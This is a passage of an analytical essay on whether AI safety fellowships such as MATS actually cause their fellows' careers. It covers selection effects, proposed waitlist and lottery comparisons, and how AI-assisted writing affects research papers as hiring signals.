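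Real fellowships do far more for their fellows than this imaginary one. But they also choose applicants carefully, partly for qualities that would help them get a job without the fellowship.

### What MATS looks for

Besides making about 120 offers to its 2,200 or so applicants for summer 2026, MATS put about 63 people on a waitlist. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest. For the track that does experimental work, MATS combined the grades into one score, using a formula set out in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*:

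0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The 600 or so people with the highest scores then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted.

MATS also scaled the research grade by how close an applicant's experience was to the mentors' topics. Suppose two applicants each get 80 out of 100 for research and 70 for the other two parts. One has worked on directly relevant questions and gets a total of 75. The other did equally good research in a distant field, so MATS multiplies the research grade by 0.6 and the total falls to 59. The first applicant is probably also more likely to end up in AI safety without any help.

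For the two cohorts before summer 2026, reviewers also scored each applicant's publication record and research independence directly, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, and the newer automated résumé review treats publications as evidence of expertise. The application form also asks about earlier AI safety courses and programs, and how long the applicant has been involved in the field, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. A reference from an AI safety organization predicted selection better than any other kind of reference.

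Many fellows arrive with research experience and with somebody in the field who will vouch for them. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents said they had published alignment research during or after MATS, but some of them would presumably have published something without the program.

### What the application scores predict

The unsigned MATS selection analysis of May 2026 uses the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well a score predicts admission. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. A score unrelated to admission has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every admitted applicant above every rejected one has an AUC of 1.

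Scores on a coding test predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, but they had almost no correlation with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found this pattern in all three cohorts that had both coding scores and mentor ratings.

Other parts of the application did somewhat better. The analyst used application features in a regression to predict each fellow's average rating for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings between fellows in three successive cohorts. The analyst summarizes this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher.

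Even these figures are probably too high, because with only 57, 67 and 55 fellows in the regressions, a formula can fit the ratings partly by luck. From the description, the regressions seem to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for each of the other two. If so, the same number of random features would on average have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variance. After the standard correction for this, the features explain none of the variance in the first cohort, about 23% in the second and 12% in the third.

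The ratings cover only people who got in, so they don't show that MATS might as well choose its fellows at random. If random choice did work as well, selection could hardly explain the placement record, because admitted applicants would be no more promising than rejected ones.

### Why a useful predictor can look useless

When everyone in a group has already passed a demanding test, their scores on it are close together, and the small differences that remain may predict very little. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation between a score and later performance among all applicants, and let u be the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. (Spread here means the standard deviation.) If the program selects on that score alone and the relationship is a straight line, the correlation among those admitted is

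r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, which is good for a selection test, and a program takes the top 120 of 2,200 applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation among fellows is about 0.38 times that among all applicants. The correlation among fellows is then only 0.22, and the share of variance explained falls from 25% to about 5%. In a group of 60 fellows, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.13 in either direction, so an analyst could easily conclude that the score was worthless.

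MATS's own data show how much the results depend on which applicants are included. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the combined score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether at least one group of mentors ranked an applicant, but only 0.68 among applicants who had reached the final stage. The analyst attributes most of the higher figure to the earlier cut, since mentors couldn't rank applicants who had already been cut. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found almost no correlation between the combined score and the results of a separate work test, but only 87 people took that test, and the analyst expected a stronger correlation in the full pool.

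Selection can even make a useful skill look harmful. A mentor will take a weak programmer only if the person is impressive in some other way, so the weak programmers who are admitted tend to be unusually good at other things. This can cancel out the strong programmers' advantage, and may partly explain why the coding test had a small or negative weight in the regressions.

The ratings are also imprecise. Mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything, so the four ratings mostly measure one overall impression. If differences in mentors' strictness caused half of the variation in that impression, even a perfect measure of ability could explain only the other half.

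More importantly, mentor ratings don't measure whether someone gets hired. An applicant's earlier publications could predict hiring very well even if they are a poor guide to how well a twelve-week project goes. The analysis has no employment data on people MATS turned away, so it can't show how much of the 80% comes from selection.

### The programs' reply

Ryan Kidd, who became chief executive of MATS in 2026, says the program aims more to speed people up than to convert them to AI safety. He says many applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who "can't find better options". He argues that without a program, a junior researcher would apply for a grant, move to a city with other researchers and hope a mentor answers their emails. He also reasons that the strongest applicants would take a full-time safety job if they could get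 one, because MATS pays less and is less prestigious.

This last argument is plausible, but it only shows that MATS was the best option a fellow had at the time. The same fellow might have got a similar job eight months later. Some people also join a program while they wait for a job to start, such as the six ARENA participants who already had job offers.

Fellows' own estimates suggest that MATS had some effect. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents (coincidentally the same as the survey's placement figure) said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Some said MATS had brought their publication forward, 14% by one to six months and 10% by more than six. But "possibly" can describe a wide range of probabilities, and people find it hard to judge what they would have done without the program.

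Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, points to another result from the MATS survey, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, she argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into the field anyway. She seems right about motivation, but a motivated person without a mentor can still get stuck, and the other 70% presumably needed the money or had something else they could do.

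If Kidd is right about the rejected applicants, many of the best of them should be visibly worse off than the fellows a year or two later. Some must have found another way into the field. Rejected applicants can apply again, and those who reapply get further than first-time applicants, although the MATS analyst couldn't tell whether they had improved or were just more determined. They can also apply to other fellowships. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026.

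The reply also implies that employers probably had a good second choice for the jobs fellows took. Kidd puts the whole field at only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. If many good people are trying to enter it, a fellowship can make a large difference to which of them gets a job, but the same facts that make Δp large in the audition model also make V small. Kidd would probably answer that the field is short of founders, grantmakers and people who can build organizations, and that a program which produces a few of them creates jobs for others. That may be true, but a placement rate counts a founder the same as a junior hire.

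### Has anyone made the comparison?

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows Program. She used AI to find their published results and checked each figure against the program's page. None of the programs had published any comparison group, even though all of them score their applicants, keep their contact details and reject most of them.

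Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but has not released them, and that MATS is working on its own updated analysis. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, said in a reply to the audit that it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

Medical researchers have compared funded and rejected applicants for decades, because funders such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keep records of the people they reject. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined every application for these grants from 1980 to 2000. It compared successful and unsuccessful applicants with an ordinary regression, then with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it, on the reasoning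 that a difference of a point or two in application scores is weak evidence of who is the better scientist. Both methods gave an estimate of about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

The increase implies that these applicants would have published about five papers without a grant, so crediting the NIH with all six would overstate its effect sixfold. According to the NBER Digest (2018), Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues later studied the same fellowships and concluded that they increased the number of scientists who go on to do NIH-funded research.

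Other grants have had less effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that winners of Russian grants in medicine showed no greater increase than rejected applicants in articles, citations or completed doctorates. The author did find a small benefit when he combined this result with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark. He attributed it to winners who had already been publishing often and were still maturing as scientists, rather than to the money.

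A safety fellowship could easily have a larger effect than an NIH fellowship, because NIH fellows are trained scientists with other ways to stay in research, while some safety fellows are changing careers. But the NIH studies show that a fellowship's effect can be much smaller than its placement rate. If a safety fellowship raised employment by the same 20%, a placement rate of 80% would have been 67% without it.

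### Following the people who just missed

MATS could start by looking up everyone who reached the final stage, whether or not they got in. Accepted and rejected finalists are much more alike than fellows and the full pool of 2,080 or so applicants who got no offer. Many people in that pool were never close to getting one, so comparing fellows with all of them would make almost any program look good. Thomas-Walters suggests using public profiles to count how many people work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.

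She would prefer a regression discontinuity, pooled across programs because each cohort is small. This is difficult at MATS because mentors make the final choice, each from their own list, so no single score separates admitted applicants from rejected ones. MATS does have a clean cutoff at an earlier stage, at about 600th place, but mentors almost never ranked people from the bottom tenths of the final stage, so the 590th applicant was hardly more likely to get in than the 610th. Comparing applicants on either side of that cutoff would measure the effect of reaching the final stage, which is probably zero.

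That leaves the waitlist. Suppose 80% of the 120 people with offers are later working in the field, compared with 60% of the 63 on the waitlist. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.16/120 + 0.24/63) ≈ 0.072

The gap of 0.20 is about 2.8 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance, so this result would pass. But even if the real gap is 0.20, the measured gap will vary by chance from cohort to cohort. The last column of the table gives the chance that a single cohort would pass the usual test.

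| Offers and waitlist, true rates | Gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting it with one cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 1.5 | 31% |
| 80% and 67% | 1.9 | 48% |
| 80% and 60% | 2.8 | 80% |
| 80% and 50% | 4.1 | 98% |

One cohort could therefore just about detect a 20-point effect. It would have about an even chance of detecting an effect proportional to the NIH one, and detecting a 10-point effect would take about four cohorts. A single study that found no clear difference would be weak evidence that the program has no effect.

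MATS wouldn't need to wait for new cohorts. The selection analysis already uses applications to five past cohorts, with names removed, but it lacks data on the later careers of rejected applicants. Using old applications this way raises a privacy problem, because people submitted them to get a place in the program. Thomas-Walters says a program would need either new consent or a documented legal justification, and should not report individual results.

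### Why the waitlist is an imperfect comparison

Mentors put some people on the waitlist because they preferred others. They may have been guessing, or they may have used interviews, work tests or writing samples, which MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists as possible extra steps. Adjusting for the application score would remove only the differences between fellows and waitlisted applicants that the score measures. If the mentors judged well, the fellows would have done better even without MATS, so comparing the two groups exaggerates what MATS did.

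Some evidence suggests that early judgments of junior researchers are poor. Thomas-Walters cites a forum post by LawrenceC in which a senior researcher looked back at ratings of 60 junior researchers. The differences between the first and later ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and the two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This evidence relies on one person's memory of one group, and even noisy judgments can be right on average.

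Waitlisted people also get in when others turn down their offers. Suppose 15 people decline, 15 from the waitlist replace them, and the program raises anyone's chance of a job from 60% to 80%. Comparing the original lists would show a gap of only about 13 points, or 1.8 standard errors. Counting the 15 replacements as admitted would restore the gap but bias the comparison, because mentors don't pick replacements at random.

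Some applicants who never get in will join another fellowship, so the comparison would measure MATS against the next-best program. That is more useful to someone choosing between programs than to a funder deciding whether to pay for fellowships at all. It is also hard to hide who attended MATS from the people classifying the outcomes, and someone who sees MATS on a profile may be quicker to call an ambiguous job a safety job.

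### A lottery for the last places

A lottery would keep mentors' preferences from biasing the comparison. MATS could admit the 80 strongest applicants as usual and fill the remaining 40 places by lottery from the next 103, all of whom mentors had already called acceptable. The 40 winners and 63 losers would then differ only by chance. A 20-point effect would be about 2.3 standard errors, so the chance of detecting it would be 62% with one cohort and almost 90% with two.

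In a discussion of the audit, one commenter proposed randomizing a whole round among the best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers, that the best of them want only the best fellows, and that MATS can't make them take anyone else. He also thinks very powerful AI will arrive too soon to justify using one cohort for an experiment whose results would take 6 to 18 months. A lottery among acceptable candidates would partly address these objections, but perhaps less than it seems. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so for many mentors the lottery would decide between their first and second choices. Following up past finalists instead would require nothing from mentors.

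Another commenter, who works with ML4Good, argued that the three best people in a group of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined, and that comparisons at the margin never include them. When someone else made a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody offered data on this. A funder could use a study at the margin to decide whether to pay for 130 places instead of 120, but the study could miss most of the program's value if that value comes mainly from helping a few exceptional people.

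Even a perfect lottery can overstate the effect of MATS, because fellows and waitlisted applicants often want the same jobs. Suppose there are 134 suitable jobs for the 183 people in the two groups. Without MATS, about 73% of each group would get one. If MATS raises the fellows' share to 80%, the waitlisted applicants' share falls to 60%, because the number of jobs is the same. The study would correctly find a 20-point gap, but MATS would have raised its fellows' chances by only 7 points and lowered the other applicants' by 13, without increasing the number of people working in the field.

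Finding out whether this happens requires asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the person hired had not applied.

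## Is it the paper that gets fellows hired?

A fellowship may well improve its fellows' chances of a job even if their papers have little to do with it. By the end of a program, a fellow has usually written something, but has also worked with a senior researcher for months and passed a selection process that rejects most applicants. Under the audition model, the paper itself helps fellows get hired, so the model is incomplete without a reason why employers would care about a paper apart from its findings.

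### A paper as a signal

Economists' standard answer is that anyone could send a signal of ability, but only able people find it worth the effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) traces this idea to a 1973 article by Michael Spence.

Suppose a safety job is worth 10 to whoever gets it, counting pay, interest and everything else. Applicants know whether they are strong or weak researchers, but the employer doesn't. On the same scale, the time and effort of writing a publishable paper come to 4 for a strong researcher and 14 for a weak one, who makes more false starts. The employer hires only people with a paper.

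A strong researcher gains 10 − 4 = 6 by writing the paper. A weak one would lose 4, since 10 − 14 = −4. So only strong researchers write papers, and the employer is right to hire them.

This example is a pure case of the audition model, because the employer never has to use the finding and writing the paper doesn't make anyone a better researcher. The paper raises a strong researcher's chance of getting the job from 0 to 1, so Δp is 1, even though its direct influence D can be zero.

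A paper distinguishes strong researchers from weak ones only while the job is worth more than the effort a strong researcher needs to write one, but less than the effort a weak researcher needs. If the job's value rises to 15, it exceeds the weak researcher's effort of 14, so weak researchers will write papers too. The same thing happens if papers become easy enough to write.

### When papers get cheaper

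Suppose AI tools reduce the effort of writing a paper to 2 for strong researchers and 7 for weak ones. Strong researchers now gain 8 from writing one and weak researchers gain 3, so both write papers. If 30% of applicants are strong, then 30% of applicants with papers are strong, and an employer who sees a paper learns nothing about whether the applicant is strong.

The employer could respond by asking for two papers. Two papers now cost strong researchers 4 and weak researchers 14, the same as one paper used to, so weak researchers drop out again. Halving everybody's costs therefore leads to more papers but doesn't destroy the signal. Whether AI narrows the gap between strong and weak researchers matters much more. The table shows how many papers an employer would have to demand before weak researchers give up.

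| Effect of AI | Cost per paper, strong | Cost per paper, weak | Papers needed | What the strong researcher has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| Halves both costs | 2 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Helps the weak more | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Makes them nearly equal | 2 | 2.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Helps the strong more | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |

If writing a paper takes weak and strong fellows nearly the same effort, employers can't tell them apart by requiring more papers. A requirement high enough to deter weak fellows would also leave strong fellows with nothing to gain from meeting it. A fellowship also lasts only a few months, which limits how many papers employers can require.

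The best evidence so far is about cover letters. Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers name a price and write a short proposal. Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a freelancer as much as cutting the price by $26, with prices ranging from $30 to $250. Well-tailored proposals also predicted who would complete the work. After the models spread, employers paid much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion.

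Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model was fitted to older data, so these figures are estimates of what losing the signal would do, not observed changes.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform, which launched its own AI writing tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between how well a cover letter was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. Freelancers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool, so here AI did narrow the gap. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation scores, which summarize past jobs, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. Total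 hiring didn't change noticeably. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift may favor established workers, since newcomers have no past jobs.

In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most. The better letters didn't get those applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters don't care much about.

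### Are papers going the same way?

A paper is much harder to fake than a cover letter. It takes months to produce and often comes with code, and its author may have to defend it in an interview. Still, there are signs of the same change in papers.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024. Once authors started using language models, they posted about 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science server SSRN than similar authors who hadn't. Papers written without AI were more likely to be published if their prose was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were less likely to be. The researchers found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

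Polished prose is therefore no longer a good sign, but it doesn't follow that a paper is no longer one. The study also left core AI research out of the productivity estimates, could not establish that the models caused the increase, and ended before today's AI agents, which can do much more of the work, existed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that one researcher with a few subscriptions can produce material for more papers in a few weeks than a typical researcher publishes in years, and that employers should stop counting papers altogether.

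*AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models how workers of different ability would use AI to produce a signal for employers. In the model, the most able workers produce their signal without AI, those in the middle supplement their own work with AI, and the least able buy the whole signal once AI is cheap enough. An employer could then receive similar-looking papers from three people of very different ability.

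One reply is that output should be judged by its quality, however somebody made it. This is quite persuasive for AI safety jobs, where people use AI all day. In his Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd says that some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews and that proficiency with it is essential. AI may even widen the gap between strong and weak researchers. In late 2025, employers told MATS that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing. That would put safety research in the last row of the table, where the signal takes less effort for strong researchers to produce and still works.

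But a paper doesn't show whether the fellow, the mentor or a second AI system noticed the bad code. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes the general point that hiring is a prediction of what someone will do next, and that past work predicts less when nobody can separate the human's contribution from the AI's.

### Testing the author

An employer can deal with this by questioning the author. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models a job market in which employers see a candidate's list of papers and the result of a test of understanding, such as an interview. The model is meant for mathematics and theoretical science, but the same reasoning applies to hiring AI safety fellows.

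People who understand their field always pass the test. Others fail it with probability τ, which measures how good the test is. Suppose again that the job is worth 10, and that studying the field deeply costs a talented applicant 4 more than letting AI write the papers. Deep study then leads to a certain job and a payoff of 6. The shortcut costs nothing extra but works only if the test misses the applicant, so its average payoff is

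10 × (1 − τ)

If interviews catch fewer than 40% of the people who don't understand their own papers (τ < 0.4), even talented applicants do better by taking the shortcut than by studying deeply.

An employer can also use the test to judge how far to trust a paper. Suppose that out of 100 applicants, 20 have studied deeply and have papers, 40 have papers that AI wrote, and the rest have none. A third of the applicants with papers understand their field. That share rises to half among those who pass a test with τ = 0.5, and to about 83% among those who pass one with τ = 0.9.

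The test becomes pointless if employers value papers so much for their own sake that they would hire anyone with a long list of them, because then nobody studies deeply. It also fails if employers think that nobody studies deeply, because they then treat every pass as luck and hire no one, which leaves applicants no reason to study deeply.

Some fields are already moving toward testing applicants. Pal and Park cite a working group in theoretical computer science that proposed reading at most three works per applicant and adding "chalk talks" to check how deeply applicants understand the technical material.

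### What employers in AI safety say they want

Marius Hobbhahn applied for AI safety jobs in 2022 and reached several final rounds but got no offers. A year later he was hiring for Apollo Research, and he described both experiences in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*. He says employers mainly want to know whether a candidate has done good work very similar to the job.

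Hobbhahn imagines two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. They have similar backgrounds and both have good ideas, but the second has also finished a three-month project with public code. Hobbhahn can judge the second candidate's skill much better, see that they finish things, and guess that they like the work. The candidate has also had three months of practice. So the same project both trains its author and shows what they can do, and an employer has little reason to care how much each effect contributed.

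A public project of this kind doesn't have to be a conference paper. Hobbhahn says that people who approached him about jobs or projects almost always mentioned one of his blog posts. He also thinks interviews work well. After running 70 to 100 of them in a year, he was surprised at how quickly he could find the limits of somebody's expertise with a good question.

Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, disagreed about résumés in the comments and considers them a very noisy way to sort people. He learns far more from the 10-hour research task he gives his MATS applicants, and he accepts many people whose résumés look mediocre.

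The employers who spoke to MATS in late 2025 put shared work and trusted references ahead of papers. John Teichman, who conducted all 23 interviews, reports that they found ordinary academic references of little use, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted references from people whose standards they knew. Some suggested that mentors fill in the same structured evaluation for every fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

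A reference works differently from a paper in Spence's model. The fellow gives up nothing for it, but the mentor loses credibility by praising people who turn out badly. AI can write the letter, but it can't supply the mentor's reputation, so references from known people should hold their value better than papers. A fellow with an unknown mentor therefore gets less out of a reference.

References may be less accurate than employers believe, though. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in one cohort. Those with a referee at an AI safety organization got an average rating of 7.65 from their MATS mentors, against 7.31 for the others, but having such a referee didn't improve the prediction once the analyst accounted for application scores. Fellows with a referee in academic machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest. This fits the remark about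 professors, but all of these fellows had already got into MATS, which makes almost any predictor look weak, and the analysis records who the referees were but not what they wrote.

Kidd gives more weight to papers than Teichman's employers did. He lists them alongside references and a selective program as sources of credibility. He also calls good research and strong references "costly signals", an economists' term, although he was talking there about getting into MATS.

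These accounts are mostly consistent if they describe different stages of hiring. Hobbhahn guesses that most tech companies working on safety get more than 100 applications per position, and he says employers interview each serious candidate for 3 to 10 hours. Interviewing 100 applicants would take 300 to 1,000 hours, so employers need a quick way to shorten the list, such as looking for a relevant project. They can then learn more from a work test or a call to the mentor. A paper could therefore strongly affect who gets an interview but have almost no effect on which of the interviewees gets the job.

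None of these sources is neutral. MATS offers its fellows mentors and references, so it benefits if employers say those matter most. Teichman's report summarizes impressions and doesn't count how many employers gave each answer. Hobbhahn wrote in 2023, when AI could do much less of a three-month project than it can now, and he had an incentive to think well of a hiring process that he ran.

### Separating a signal from training

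People who wrote papers will usually do better in their jobs than people who didn't, whether the writing taught them something or they were stronger to begin with. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which people learned the same amount but had different evidence of it, or had the same evidence but learned different amounts.

Conference decisions offer a way to test whether employers respond to a paper as a signal, apart from what its author learned by writing it. An author whose paper barely gets into a conference has learned as much as one whose paper barely misses, but only the first can list it as accepted. If employers hire the first more often, they are responding to the signal. The test requires acceptance to be close to random for borderline papers, and the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel says in *We Are Over-Indexing on Paper Acceptance* that it is practically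 a coin flip for those in the "messy middle".

No one seems to have run this comparison on safety fellows, and it would need many papers. If acceptance raised an author's chance of a job from 60% to 80%, a study would need about 80 papers on each side of the acceptance cutoff to detect the difference four times out of five. Few programs have that many borderline papers, so several would have to pool their records.

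Authors on the two sides of the acceptance line may also differ a little. In 2021 the conference NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that some authors replied in detail only to the committee that liked their paper better. In ordinary reviewing, too, authors who respond more energetically may get a borderline paper accepted, and they may also search harder for jobs.

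More importantly, the test measures only the value of acceptance. Employers can often already read a rejected paper online, and its author can submit it to the next conference. If fellows with accepted and rejected papers found jobs equally often, employers might be judging papers for themselves, or they might not care about papers at all. Looking at fellows whose findings another team published first would help to distinguish these explanations, because those fellows learned just as much but lost most of the credit.

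A program could measure training more directly. Nanda's applicants do a 10-hour task before they start, so fellows could do a new one at the end, with graders who don't know which came first. Rejected finalists would do both tasks too, since people may improve over six months anyway. If the fellows improved no more than the rejected finalists, the fellowship would be selecting and certifying people rather than teaching them the skills the task covers.

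If a paper is just a signal, it should matter less in later decisions, once the employer has seen the person work. A manager deciding on promotions has a year of evidence and doesn't need an old publication list. Cui and colleagues found a related pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers with recent hiring experience were quicker to stop relying on cover letters. AI safety employers prefer people they have already worked with, which also suggests that they use papers as a signal, but this preference doesn't show whether writing a paper taught anybody anything.

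### Fellows with papers and no job at a lab

The spring 2024 extension at MATS is the clearest example of fellows publishing without getting the jobs they hoped for. Three-quarters of its fellows published, and most were aiming for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case in its follow-up of a fellow joining one as planned.

Evidently, neither a paper nor the other things on Kidd's list were enough to get these fellows hired. They had been through MATS selection and needed their mentors' endorsement to join the extension. Some lacked other things that labs wanted. Most of those who answered an exit survey worried about technical readiness, including labs' demands for three to five years of engineering experience. Others had visa problems. Employers later told MATS that labs tend to give their existing engineers the jobs that put safety research into products, which leaves outsiders competing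 for a smaller number of research jobs.

The result may also depend more on who joins an extension than on papers. A fellow with a lab offer at the end of the main program had less reason to stay on. MATS didn't report whether the fellows who had published found better jobs than the others. The follow-up covered 18 people and about a quarter of the cohort hadn't published, so the comparison group would have been four or five people.

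Mentors in the preceding winter program expected papers to be easier to get than jobs. According to MATS, they thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference and 41% could get an offer from a safety team. If they were right, at least 36% of those fellows could have gotten such a paper but not an offer.

### Which came first?

The employment answers in the 2025 survey of MATS alumni are too doubtful to rely on. If they were accurate, most fellows from the latest two phases would have found jobs without a published paper, since they reported jobs far more often than papers.

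The publication figures are more reliable. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* adds a separate count, based on a tracker of alumni papers. Its table sorts people by the last phase they attended.

| Program | Left after the main phase, share with a paper | Stayed for the extension, share with a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sixth | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
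| Seventh | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Ninth | 12 of 87 (14%) | No figure |

By the time of this count, fellows from the ninth program had had about six months to publish, and one in seven had done so. Of the eighth program's fellows, 59% had a paper by then, compared with 36% of those who answered the 2025 survey. Most of the difference is probably due to papers that came out between the survey and the count. An employer who hires within six months of the main phase will therefore usually find nothing published, and has to rely on a draft, a talk, an interview or the mentor's word.

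People who stayed for the extension published more often than those who didn't in every program with figures for both groups. They had more time to finish, but they had also been good enough for MATS to keep, so the table can't show how much the extension itself helped.

Employers may also have learned little from some of the papers. For the two latest programs, the best predictor of whether a fellow would publish was the score MATS had given to their earlier publications. A third good paper changes an employer's opinion of a fellow less than a first one does. Career changers benefit most from having a paper to show employers, but they seem less likely to publish one.

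Alumni don't single out their papers. In the 2025 survey, the closest answer was a stronger résumé, which would also cover the MATS name. Even if all 30 people who chose it were thinking of their papers, that is only about a quarter of the 123 respondents. More people named skill, as they did in the 2024 survey by MATS. But some may have gained that skill by writing the paper, and alumni may prefer to believe that they improved than that they acquired a credential.

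### When the employer runs the program

In Spence's model, an employer needs signals because it can't see ability. This fits an outside employer reading applications, but it fits Anthropic poorly when it is deciding whether to hire one of its own fellows, because its researchers supervise them for four months. Even at an hour a week, the minimum at MATS, a mentor would spend about 17 hours talking with the fellow, compared with the 3 to 10 hours Hobbhahn had for a job candidate. The mentor also reads the code and sees what the fellow does when an experiment fails.

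By then the mentor has already judged the fellow by working with them, so the finished paper can't add much. Anthropic's own figures fit this reading. Over 80% of early fellows produced papers and a little over 40% got offers, so many fellows must have finished a paper without getting an offer. Something other than producing a paper must have distinguished the fellows Anthropic wanted to hire.

That could still have been the quality of the papers. A mentor's opinion of a fellow depends partly on the research, and some of the people who approve a hire won't have worked with the fellow and may want to read something. It would also be odd for Anthropic to aim for public papers if only observation mattered. It could observe fellows just as well while they did internal engineering, and it would learn more about how they handle a large codebase. Perhaps it wants the findings, or perhaps it asks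 for papers because good applicants want them, since most fellows will have to find work elsewhere.

Anthropic could check this by having mentors rate each fellow halfway through the fellowship, before there is a draft. If those ratings predict who gets offers, and taking the finished papers into account improves the prediction very little, then the paper isn't what gets fellows hired at Anthropic. The paper should matter more at other employers, because nobody there has watched the fellow work.

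A paper should matter most to the fellows Anthropic turns down. Suppose 50 of 100 fellows are strong, and Anthropic makes offers to 35 of the strong ones and 5 of the others. Only 15 of the remaining 60 are strong. An outside employer who knows this will be wary of anyone who leaves without an offer, and a good paper is one of the few ways for those 15 to stand out. The employer should be less wary if Anthropic had only a few openings, because then it must have turned down many people it would have liked to keep.

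## How can a paper's influence be told apart from its author's career?

To compare a paper's direct influence with its career value, an evaluator has to put them on the same scale. This is easy with invented numbers but harder when a lab hires the author and then starts using her method, because the lab might have adopted it even without hiring her.

### Adding up what a paper does

The simplest accounting is

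value of a paper = D + Δp × V

where D is direct influence and Δp × V is career value, as before. Somebody else would usually have had the job, so V is the author's contribution minus that person's.

Noor, the invented fellow, has a method for detecting when a model hides its reasoning. Her paper raises her chance of a job at a lab from 30% to 50%, so Δp is 0.2. She would do safety work worth 40 units in that job, and the runner-up would do work worth 30 in the same job, so V is 10 and the paper's career value is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. If the method itself is worth another 2 units to the people who use it, the paper is worth 4 units in total.

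| If the lab didn't hire Noor, it would hire | V | Career value | Value of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would contribute 30 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Someone who would contribute 40 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody | 40 | 8 | 10 |

If an equally good candidate would otherwise have gotten the job, the career value is zero, however much the paper helped Noor. Anyone who treats a placement record as a measure of impact is using the last row, because the record counts her job as a gain regardless of who else applied.

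The middle row assumes that Noor and the runner-up have equally good alternatives. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) points out that taking a job frees the person who would otherwise have had it to do something else. If the runner-up then finds another safety job, while Noor would have left the field, hiring Noor is a net gain for the field even though the two are equally able. If the runner-up leaves the field, while Noor would have found another safety job, hiring her is a net loss.

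The gap between the best applicant and the runner-up depends on how ability is distributed. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, simulated hiring rounds in a spreadsheet. When ability followed a bell curve, the gap shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations as the pool grew. When a few people were far better than everyone else, the gap widened as more people applied. Even then, an employer hiring ten people had little reason to prefer the tenth-best applicant to the eleventh, because the gap between them was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. 80,000 Hours was unsure which kind of distribution real jobs have.

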